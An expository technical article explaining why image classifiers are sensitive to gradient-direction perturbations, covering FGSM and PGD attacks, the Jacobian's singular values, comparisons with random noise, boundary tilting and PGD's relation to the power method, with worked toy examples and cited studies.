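# Why adversarial images are sensitive to gradient-direction perturbations: explanations from the Jacobian

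## Adversarial images, gradient attacks and the Jacobian

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered by a small, computed amount so that an image classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Random noise of the same size rarely has the same effect, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. An image with thousands of pixel values can change in thousands of independent directions, and a neural network may respond strongly to a few of them and hardly at all to the rest. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these responses near a given image, and one family of explanations for adversarial images starts from it.

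### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. The network's layers turn this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. A final function, softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

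The margin is the logit of the current label minus the highest other logit. If an image of a cat has a cat logit of 2.0, a dog logit of 1.5, and lower logits for all other classes, the margin is 0.5. An attacker starts with a clean image, meaning an unmodified one that the classifier labels correctly, and tries to make the margin negative.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that small perturbations can easily make deep networks misclassify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the shortest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried on every network. One of their small networks for handwritten digits got every digit wrong after computed changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, but made no errors when they added random noise of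 size 0.1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, used gradients in a similar way to get malicious PDF files past detectors. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the two groups with independent discoveries and traces adversarial inputs against linear spam filters back to 2004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient step was often enough, without a search.

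### Limits on the perturbation

Adversarial attacks need a definition of a "small" perturbation, and two measures of size are standard. The l2 length is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. An l2 limit of ε keeps the altered image within a ball of radius ε around the original, while an l-infinity limit of ε keeps it within a box where every pixel value can change by up to ε at the same time.

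The l-infinity and l2 measures can give very different numbers for the same perturbation. Images in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 values each. A change of 0.031 to every value (about 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale) has an l-infinity size of 0.031 and an l2 length of about 1.7. So saying that an attack and some noise are "the same size" means little without specifying the measure. Carlini and Wagner also caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

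### The one-step attack and PGD

Both attacks increase some quantity, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss gradient is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it in one forward and one backward pass.

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, works under an l-infinity limit:

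1. Compute the loss gradient at the clean image.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Add ε to every pixel value with a positive sign and subtract ε from every one with a negative sign.

The sign step can discard the gradient's magnitudes because each pixel value may change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The largest first-order increase in the loss therefore comes from changing every pixel by the full ε. An l2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, and the best step runs along the gradient itself. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the best single step for the whole family of such limits, with the sign step as the l-infinity case. Using the sign step on handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at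 an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current image.
3. Take a step of size α, along the sign of the gradient for an l-infinity limit or along the gradient scaled to unit length for an l2 limit.
4. If the result lies outside the limit, move it back to the nearest allowed point. For l-infinity this means clipping each pixel's change to ε; for l2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.
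5. Repeat from step 2.

Projected gradient descent raises the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Biggio and colleagues had already used its basic loop, a gradient step followed by a projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied the l-infinity version from many random starts and found that the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. The fixed step size is a known weakness, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a variant that halves the step when progress stalls.

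PGD computes a new gradient at each intermediate image, so its final perturbation may not resemble the gradient at the clean image. Mądry and colleagues observed adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against that gradient. The phrase "the gradient direction" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the image at which the gradient was computed.

### The Jacobian, with an example

The Jacobian J(x) at image x has one row per logit and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the row's logit changes as the column's pixel value changes. A small perturbation v changes the logits by approximately J(x)v, the Jacobian response.

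Take a classifier with three pixels and two classes, whose Jacobian at the cat image above is:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog logit | 2 | 3 | −2 |

Brightening pixel 3 by 0.1 raises the cat logit by 0.2 and lowers the dog logit by 0.2. The combined change in the logits has length 0.28, which is an amplification of 2.8. Brightening pixel 1 by the same amount moves the logits by 0.3 and 0.2, an amplification of 3.6.

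The singular value decomposition picks out the directions for which this amplification takes its extreme values. It yields a set of perpendicular input directions, the right singular vectors, whose responses are perpendicular to one another too. Each singular value is the amplification along its direction. To find them here, multiply J by its own transpose. The result is a 2-by-2 matrix with 17 on the diagonal and 8 off it; its eigenvalues are 25 and 9, and their square roots, 5 and 3, are the singular values. For a step of length 1, treating the Jacobian as constant, the responses are:

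| Right singular vector | Amplification | Change in cat and dog logits | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | +3.54, +3.54 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 4)/√18 | 3 | +2.12, −2.12 | +4.24 |
| (2, −2, −1)/3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The Jacobian maps the sphere of all perturbations of length 1 to a filled ellipse of logit changes, with half-axes of length 5 and 3. It maps perturbations along the last direction to zero. A real classifier with 10 classes and 3,072 pixel values has at least 3,062 independent directions like this at every image.

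Papers on this topic often summarize the Jacobian by its spectral norm and its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 5, and it is the greatest response that any perturbation of length 1 can produce. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared singular values, here √34 or about 5.8, which also equals the square root of the sum of squared entries. It determines the response to noise, because the root-mean-square response to a random perturbation of length 1 across n pixel values is the Frobenius norm divided by √n, or 3.4 in the example.

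The last column of the table shows that the most strongly amplified direction raises both logits equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so it is useless to an attacker. The margin's gradient is the difference between the two rows of the Jacobian, (1, −1, 4), and the efficient attack steps against that vector. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of networks that predict brain responses to images, similarly distinguishes the top right-singular vector, which maximises the total change over all outputs, from the gradient of a single output, which an attack on that output follows.

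The size of the perturbation an attacker needs also depends on the difference vector. Its l2 length is 4.24, so a margin of 0.5 needs a perturbation of l2 length at least 0.5/4.24, about 0.12. Under an l-infinity limit, the divisor is the sum of the absolute entries, 6, and the minimum is about 0.083. Balda and colleagues prove the general form of this bound for the linear approximation, using gaps between class probabilities, and the algebra is the same for logits. A classifier can therefore be fragile at an image because its gradients are large or because its margin is small, and the Jacobian covers only the gradients.

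### Why the Jacobian is constant in patches

Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero otherwise. At any given image each unit is therefore a switch, either on or off. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the Jacobian of a network with L layers as

J(x) = W_L Φ_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ Φ_1 W_1

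where each W is a layer's weight matrix (a convolution is also a matrix multiplication) and each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The formula follows from the chain rule, applied layer by layer. With smooth activation functions, the slopes of those functions take the place of the ones and zeros.

The image affects this product only through the switches. As long as a perturbation v flips none of them, J(x) stays the same and J(x)v is the exact change in the logits. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of images into regions and is a linear map plus a constant inside each one. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that when a single switch flips at the border between two regions, the Jacobian changes by a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column from the layers after the unit and a row from the layers before it. An adversarial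 perturbation may cross many such borders. How much the Jacobian changes along the way depends on training and has to be measured. Roth and colleagues found that networks behave much more linearly around the data after adversarial training, which uses adversarial images computed against the model itself.

Because J(x) is a product of layer matrices, multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound on its spectral norm. This bound is often very loose, since the layers need not amplify the same directions and half the ReLUs may be inactive. Szegedy and colleagues list such bounds for eight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and their product is roughly 800,000 before counting the normalisation layers. They stress that a small bound would rule out adversarial images, but a large one does not prove that they exist. Lower bounds are harder to obtain. *Most Convolutional Networks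 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gets one for networks with random weights by showing that each further layer, with high probability, does not shrink a fixed vector too much.

### The loss gradient is a different object

By the chain rule, the loss gradient equals the transposed Jacobian times the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, that derivative is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. The loss gradient is therefore a single vector, a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

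For the cat image, logits of 2.0 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so the weights are −0.38 and +0.38. The loss gradient is 0.38 × (−1, 1, −4), which lies exactly along the more weakly amplified of the two directions in the table. This toy example exaggerates the mismatch between the gradient and the most amplified direction, since Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of trained networks align strongly with the dominant singular vectors. However, the definitions do not guarantee that alignment.

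The size of the loss gradient can mislead, as well as its direction. Multiplying every logit of the toy classifier by 100 changes no labels and makes the Jacobian 100 times larger. But the margin is now 50, so the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻²² and the loss gradient is almost zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its loss gradient was zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD made little progress and the model looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decisions, restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness. A small loss gradient can therefore mean either that the logits barely change near the image or just that the network is confident. Attackers often avoid this ambiguity by using the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss.

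### Three separate questions

To explain why a gradient step changes the output more than a random step of the same length, we compare the two directions at one image, using the Jacobian at that image.

The direction of an attack depends on how the loss gradient is oriented relative to the Jacobian's singular vectors. Repeating the gradient step also affects the direction, since PGD resembles the power method, a routine for finding the top singular vector of a matrix.

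Is an adversarial image itself more sensitive than the clean image it came from? Now there are two images and two Jacobians to compare.

In a purely linear classifier, gradient steps still work better than random ones and attacks still flip labels, but the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so the logits are exactly as sensitive at the adversarial image as at the clean one. In a ReLU network, that sensitivity can change only if some ReLUs switch on or off between the two images. The loss gradient, however, can grow even when the Jacobian stays the same. As the toy image moves from a margin of 0.5 to the point where the label flips, the softmax weights rise from 0.38 to 0.5 and the loss gradient grows by about a third.

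## Why a gradient step changes the output more than random noise of the same size

Let g be the gradient of a single network output, such as one logit or the margin, at a given image. As long as the network stays close to linear, moving the image by v changes this output by about the dot product g·v. A step of length e along g changes it by about e‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g, and no other step of that length changes it more.

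Random noise does not favor the direction of g. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. This remains true however we rotate the axes, so we can choose the first axis to lie along g. A step of length e along u then changes the output by e‖g‖ times the first entry of u. The mean squared change is therefore e²‖g‖²/d, and the root-mean-square change is e‖g‖/√d.

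A gradient step changes the output √d times as much as a typical random step of the same size, where d is the number of values in the image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. At 224×224, the usual input size for ImageNet, a colour image has 150,528 values and the factor is about 388.

A random step is very unlikely to come close to the gradient step's effect, because the first entry of u is very nearly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, even a tenth of the gradient step's effect is 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one random step in 50 million has an effect that large. The three-pixel classifier from the previous section illustrates this poorly, because its gap is only a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

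### The gap under an l-infinity limit

Under an l-infinity limit, the best attack is the sign step, which changes the output by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient g, the sum of its absolute entries. If noise adds or subtracts ε at random, the contributions of the pixels partly cancel. The average squared change is then the sum of the squared contributions, so the typical change is ε times the l2 norm of g.

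The ratio of the attack's effect on the output to the noise's effect is now the l1 norm of g divided by its l2 norm. It ranges from 1, when the output depends on a single pixel value, to √d, when all the entries of g have the same magnitude. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an effect smaller by another factor of √3, because most pixel values then change by less than ε.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took a network that distinguishes aeroplanes from cats in CIFAR-10 and moved each image along its loss gradient until the label changed. The successful perturbations had an average l1 norm of about 41 and an average l2 norm of about 1.2. Each perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, so the gradient's own ratio of l1 to l2 norm is roughly 35, out of a maximum of 55. This means the gradient is spread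 over much of the image, though not evenly.

### From one output to the whole Jacobian

The logit vector's typical response to random noise of length 1 is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm divided by √d, because on average 1/d of the noise's squared length lies along each right singular vector. Its largest response to a perturbation of that length is the spectral norm.

The stable rank r of the Jacobian is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It is roughly the number of input directions that strongly affect the output. It is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the others, and it equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. A step in the best direction changes the output √(d/r) times as much as typical noise of the same size. For the three-pixel classifier, r is 34/25, or 1.36, so this factor is √(3/1.36), or about 1.5.

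The stable rank cannot exceed the number of logits. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, so the gap between the best direction and random noise is at least √(3072/10), or about 17. The minimum for an ImageNet classifier is about 12. These bounds hold for any weights, including those of untrained and adversarially trained networks. A large gap follows from having far more pixel values than classes, so it is not evidence of a defect in a particular network.

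### Does high dimension make a classifier fragile?

The factor √d compares two perturbations, and says nothing about how small an attack can be. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that high dimension explains this too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than about 1/255. The l-infinity size is the natural measure of such changes.
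2. Take a linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output grows by εmn.
3. The limit ε stays fixed as n grows, but εmn grows in proportion to n. With enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large one.
4. Neural networks are close to linear by design, because ReLUs and similar units are easier to train. The same attack should therefore work on them.

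For the fourth step, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's ten logits for a handwritten 4 as they scaled the sign step up and down. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that a purely linear model is vulnerable. With ε at 0.25, logistic regression's error on handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is about 64 steps on the 255-step scale, far above the threshold in the first step of the argument. They argue that it is acceptable because these digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them.

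Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the third step. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, the unit's output on the unmodified image, w·x, also grows in proportion to n, so the relative change in output stays constant.

They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the label of 99% of the digits took perturbations of l2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √d, which is 28 for the small images and 200 for the large ones, gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. The attack was therefore no harder to see in the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

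I think the disagreement comes down to how the margin grows with the number of pixels.

If the weights were unrelated to the image, the positive and negative terms in w·x would largely cancel, the sum would grow only as √n, and the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues would hold. Trained weights match whatever distinguishes the classes, so the terms reinforce one another, and in the enlarged digits the margin grew as fast as the attack's effect.

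Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs that has no adversarial images, even though it responds 100 times more strongly to a gradient step than to typical noise of the same size. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training, the weights are near zero on the left and equal on the right. Moving an image along the gradient therefore turns a black right half grey and then white, which changes the class for a human viewer as well.

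Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. The images in a data set vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt sharply along a direction of low variation and still classify nearly all the images correctly. The tilted boundary passes close to the images, though, so a short step across it changes the label. In their idealised example with normally distributed data, the standard deviation along one direction is a thousandth of that along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabelled only 0.2% of the data.

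They attribute the tilt to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained without regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), the classifier fitted every training image and became vulnerable to barely visible, noise-like perturbations. On the 3s and 7s, weaker regularisation increased the angle between the weight vector and the difference of the class averages from 4 to 83 degrees. These results are for linear classifiers, and the argument for deep networks is that the perturbations that fool them also look like noise.

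The √d comparison still holds despite the objection. Tanay and Griffin themselves accept that, in high dimensions, random noise rarely points towards a nearby boundary. But high dimension does not by itself imply fragility. The attack's length depends on the margin and its gradient, which both depend on the data and the training. The dimension determines how much longer than the attack random noise has to be to reach the boundary.

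### How far noise must go to change the label

To reach a flat decision boundary, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended the result.

The first extension covers partly random noise, where an attacker can freely combine m randomly drawn directions. The part of the gradient that lies within those directions has about m/d of its squared length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest attack. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. To demonstrate this kind of restricted attack, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The words were invisible in the final image, which the network mislabelled as a pineapple.

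They also allowed for curved boundaries, which matter for roughly the following reason. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance r. Random noise long enough to reach a flat boundary moves the input about √d × r sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R), which is dr²/(2R) when s = √d × r. The √d rule requires this departure to be small compared with r, so R must be much larger than dr/2.

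Fawzi and colleagues define R as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where the boundary bends most. For a single random direction, their theorem requires R to be at least 5d times r, multiplied by a further constant that depends on the desired confidence, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, R must be more than 15,000 times r.

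Their measurements fit the theory well. They tested four combinations of network and data set on 1,000 images each, with m ranging from all the dimensions down to a hundredth of them. The average ratio of measured to predicted length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. However, the smallest m was still about 30 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, so the tests did not cover a single direction, where the condition on curvature is much stricter. They did not measure R, which is difficult in so many dimensions, but the boundary between any two classes looked almost flat in the two-dimensional slices they plotted.

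### Noise against trained networks

Sutton and colleagues compared gradient attacks with random noise. They trained a separate small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The network for aeroplanes and cats labelled 95.2% of test images correctly, and a step along the gradient changed the label for 86% of those images. For each image whose label the attack changed, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's l2 length, and checked whether any changed the label.

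| Noise radius, as a multiple of the attack's length | Test images that at least one of 2,000 noise samples fooled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 32% |

Random noise of the same length as the gradient step almost never changes the classification. Noise ten times as long does so much more often than it would if the decision boundary were flat. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε, noise from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2). With δ at ten times ε and d at 3,072, this bound is about one in ten million, so all 2,000 noise samples should fail on nearly every image. On one cat image, however, 83 of the 2,000 changed the classification.

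A likely reason is that ε is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the attack searched along a single gradient direction. A flat boundary at about a third of the attack's length would produce the 83 successes. Curvature could also contribute, since noise this strong moves the image far from the original. The √d rule works well for small noise but poorly for noise strong enough to obscure the image.

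Random noise ten times as long as the attack fooled two standard ImageNet networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the higher dimension may be responsible, and the √d rule also predicts that noise this long relative to the attack has less effect in higher dimensions.

Training on random noise also does little to help a network resist attacks. The noise barely moves an image along the gradient, and about half the time it moves the image away from the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with ±ε added at random to each pixel, the error rate under the sign attack was still 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

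Sutton and colleagues repeated the test on nine other pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. After training with noise of up to ±1 per pixel value, the full range of the image, accuracy on ships and trucks fell from 95.8% to 74.6%, and the attack still worked on 62% of the images that the network classified correctly. For automobiles and birds, the attack worked on 98.8% of such images, up from 86.1%. For some pairs, the average change needed to fool the network was larger after training with noise. Sutton and colleagues warn that this increase may be misleading, because the less accurate networks misclassify the most fragile images even before the attack, which removes those images from the average.

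### Noise that leans towards the attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted an image as fooled if any one of them changed the label. Under an l-infinity limit ε, this search fooled a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on far fewer images than gradient attacks did, until ε became large. The effects of random steps roughly follow a bell curve, so large effects are very rare. In a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, the best of 700,000 random steps has only about 1.2% of the effect of a gradient step of the same l2 length.

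Rossolini then studied perturbations between pure noise and the attack. Let v be the attack's perturbation scaled to length 1. The method draws a Gaussian noise vector with a standard deviation of 1 per entry, adds κv to it, and rescales the sum to the size of the original attack. The directional perturbation risk is the share of these samples that change the label.

The concentration parameter κ controls how strongly the noise is biased towards the attack. At zero the noise is unbiased, and as κ grows the samples approach the attack. The Gaussian part has a length of about √d, or 388 for ImageNet, so the effect of κ depends on its size relative to √d. The cosine of the angle between a sample and the attack averages about κ/√(d + κ²). Rossolini's reference value for κ is the fourth root of d, about 19 for ImageNet, which gives a cosine of 0.05. At this value the noise is almost perpendicular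 to the attack, but about 20 times better aligned with it than unbiased noise typically is.

The table below gives Rossolini's results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 images, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. The cosines in the last column come from the formula above.

| Attack | Images the attack fools | Biased noise that fools the network, κ ≈ 19 | κ at which 25% of the noise succeeds | Cosine at that κ |
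|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 0.13 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 0.37 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 0.53 |

PGD with 20 steps fools the network on every image, but noise with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to PGD's perturbation succeeds only 1.5% of the time. This low rate alone does not establish Rossolini's conclusion that PGD exploits extremely narrow ranges of directions, because a perfectly flat boundary would also produce a low rate. The noise moves only a twentieth of its length in PGD's direction, so it would usually fall short of a flat boundary unless PGD's perturbation were about twenty times longer than needed to cross it.

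The l-infinity limit weakens the noise further. Rossolini rescales each noise vector so that its largest entry equals ε. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian entries is typically more than four times the standard deviation, so most pixel values change by much less than ε, and the noise has less than a quarter of the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. The l2 experiments avoid this problem, but their figure for 20-step PGD is still only 6.9% at a length of 2.

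The difference between the attacks is better evidence that the network is not linear. In a linear two-class model, PGD would produce the same perturbation as the single gradient step, so noise leaning towards either would work equally well. In ResNet-50, noise leaning towards the single step succeeds about six times as often as noise leaning towards the PGD perturbation under the 4/255 limit, and about three times as often in the l2 test. The later steps of PGD seem to adapt the perturbation to gradients found only further along its path, and noise that moves the image off that path loses the benefit.

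## Why PGD finds the directions a network amplifies most

The singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into separate channels. Each channel takes the part of a perturbation that lies along one right singular vector v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and turns it into a logit change along a matching direction u, the left singular vector:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ⋯

Backpropagation uses the same channels in reverse. Let w be the logit gradient, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The loss gradient with respect to the pixels is then

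Jᵀw = σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + ⋯

Every loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of right singular vectors. The weight on each vector is its singular value times u·w, which measures how well the channel's logit change, u, aligns with w, the logit change that raises the loss fastest. Directions with a singular value of zero get no weight. These are the great majority of directions, so leaving them out accounts for most of the gradient's advantage over random noise.

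Among the remaining directions, the factor σ gives more weight to those the network amplifies strongly. Suppose a Jacobian has two nonzero singular values, 10 and 5, and the logit gradient has equal components along u₁ and u₂. The loss gradient then contains v₁ and v₂ in the ratio 2 to 1. A step of length 1 along the loss gradient changes the logits by 9.2, out of a maximum of 10. A step of the same length along an equal mixture of v₁ and v₂ would change them by 7.9.

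The factor u·w can cancel this preference. In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, the most amplified direction raises the cat and dog logits equally, so u₁·w is zero and the loss gradient has no component along v₁. For any network trained with cross-entropy, the entries of the logit gradient add up to zero, so the loss gradient has no component along a singular direction that shifts all the logits equally, however large its singular value.

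### PGD as a power method

The power method finds the top singular vector of a matrix by multiplying by the matrix and its transpose over and over. It starts from a random vector v₀ and repeats two passes:

- Forward: uₖ = Jvₖ₋₁, scaled to length 1.
- Backward: vₖ = Jᵀuₖ, scaled to length 1.

Before the scaling, one round multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by σ². With singular values of 10 and 5, the two components grow by factors of 100 and 25, so their ratio quadruples each round. If they start equal, the ratio is 64 to 1 after three rounds.

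Roth and colleagues showed that PGD can perform exactly this calculation. Their version of the attack maximises the length of the change in the logits, ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖, where f gives the logits, x is the clean image and x* the perturbed one. Under an l2 limit of ε, a step looks like this:

1. Forward: run the current image xₖ₋₁ through the network, subtract the clean logits, and scale the difference f(xₖ₋₁) − f(x) to length 1. Call it uₖ.
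2. Backward: backpropagate uₖ to the pixels, which gives J(xₖ₋₁)ᵀuₖ, and scale this to length 1. Call it vₖ.
3. Move to xₖ₋₁ + αvₖ, where α is the step size, and project back to the allowed distance from x.

Suppose the Jacobian is the same everywhere within the limit. The logit difference in the first step is then exactly J times the current perturbation, as in the power method's forward pass, and the second step is the backward pass. The third step still differs because it adds vₖ to the old perturbation instead of replacing it. But as α grows without bound, the old perturbation becomes negligible next to αvₖ and the projection returns x + εvₖ, which makes the two procedures identical.

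Their Theorem 1 states this for a wider family of limits, and for training as well as for the attack. The conditions are:

- The allowed perturbations all lie inside the ReLU region of the clean image, so that no unit switches on or off.
- The step size α goes to infinity.
- The attack's loss is the lq norm of the difference between the clean and perturbed logits, and the limit on the perturbation is an lp norm, where p and q can each be 1, 2 or infinity.

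Under these conditions, adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to training with a penalty on the (p, q)-operator norm of the Jacobian. This norm is the largest lq change in the logits that a perturbation of lp size 1 can produce. When p and q are both 2, it is the spectral norm, and the perturbation that produces the largest change is the top right singular vector.

By the theorem, the two iterations have the same update equations, but this does not guarantee that either has converged. To converge, the power method needs a largest singular value strictly above the second, a starting vector not perpendicular to v₁, and enough rounds. The attack also cannot start at the clean image, because the logit difference there is zero and has no direction.

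The best direction also depends on the limit. Under an l-infinity limit, the backward pass ends with a sign step, and the most effective perturbation is generally not an ordinary singular vector. In the three-pixel classifier, a change of (1, 1, 0), along the top singular vector, moves the logits by 5 and 5, a length of 7.1. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the third pixel can change as well, and (1, 1, 1) moves the logits by 7 and 3, a length of 7.6. Finding the best such perturbation is NP-hard in general, so the iteration may find one that is good but not the best.

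### How much the step size and the loss matter

Practical attacks take small steps, so each step keeps most of the old perturbation. Roth and colleagues, for example, used ten steps of 0.2ε in their adversarial training. The table gives the ratio of the v₁ component to the v₂ component for the example with singular values of 10 and 5. The first two columns of ratios start from equal v₁ and v₂ components at the edge of the allowed ball. The last column assumes a constant logit gradient with equal components along u₁ and u₂.

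| Steps | Norm loss, unlimited step size | Norm loss, steps of 0.2ε | Constant logit gradient, unlimited step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 2 |

Ten ordinary steps have about the same effect as one round of the power method. They increasingly favour v₁, but a perturbation with a ratio of 4.5 to 1 still differs noticeably from a pure singular vector.

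The last column is closer to what most attacks do, because they use cross-entropy. The norm loss has a feedback loop, in which the logit change from one step sets the logit direction for the next, so the attack pushes harder on whatever the network amplified in the previous step. The cross-entropy logit gradient instead depends only on the correct label and the current logits. Over a short path the probabilities barely change, so the logit gradient stays nearly constant and each step adds the same 2 to 1 mixture as the one before.

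With two classes, this holds exactly and for any distance within a linear region. The logit gradient always points along (−1, 1), and PGD rescales every step, so only the gradient's direction affects the step. An attack that takes a thousand steps from the clean image therefore ends where a single full-length step would.

With more classes there is some feedback, but it only affects which classes the attack pushes towards. Suppose a cat image has logits of 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 1 for horse. The logit gradient is about (−0.49, 0.31, 0.19), so the attack raises the dog and horse logits together, with 62% of the upward weight on dog. If the dog logit rises fastest and the logits reach 0, 4 and 1, the gradient becomes (−0.98, 0.94, 0.05), and dog has 95% of the weight. PGD is then mainly increasing the difference between the dog and cat logits, and the perturbation it adds is the gradient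 of that difference.

PGD with the norm loss therefore reaches the top singular vector if the Jacobian stays constant and the steps are large or numerous enough. PGD with cross-entropy approaches it only if σ₁ is so much larger than the other singular values that it outweighs any mismatch in the logits, or if u₁ points along the difference between the classes under attack. Otherwise it produces a mixture of singular vectors whose weights depend on those classes.

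The mixture is usually better for an attacker. On the three-pixel classifier, an attack that met every condition of Theorem 1 under an l2 limit would converge to (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the margin unchanged, so the classifier would still label the image a cat.

Some losses have the feedback loop without this defect. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and its successor, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), used the power method to compute adversarial directions several years before Theorem 1. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those at the clean image. Its gradient at the clean image is zero, so for small perturbations the loss depends mainly on its second derivatives, and the worst perturbation is the top eigenvector of the matrix H that contains them. Computing all the eigenvectors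 would be far too slow for images, so the method starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies by H, using backpropagation at a slightly shifted image. In the 2017 paper, one round was enough for good results in training.

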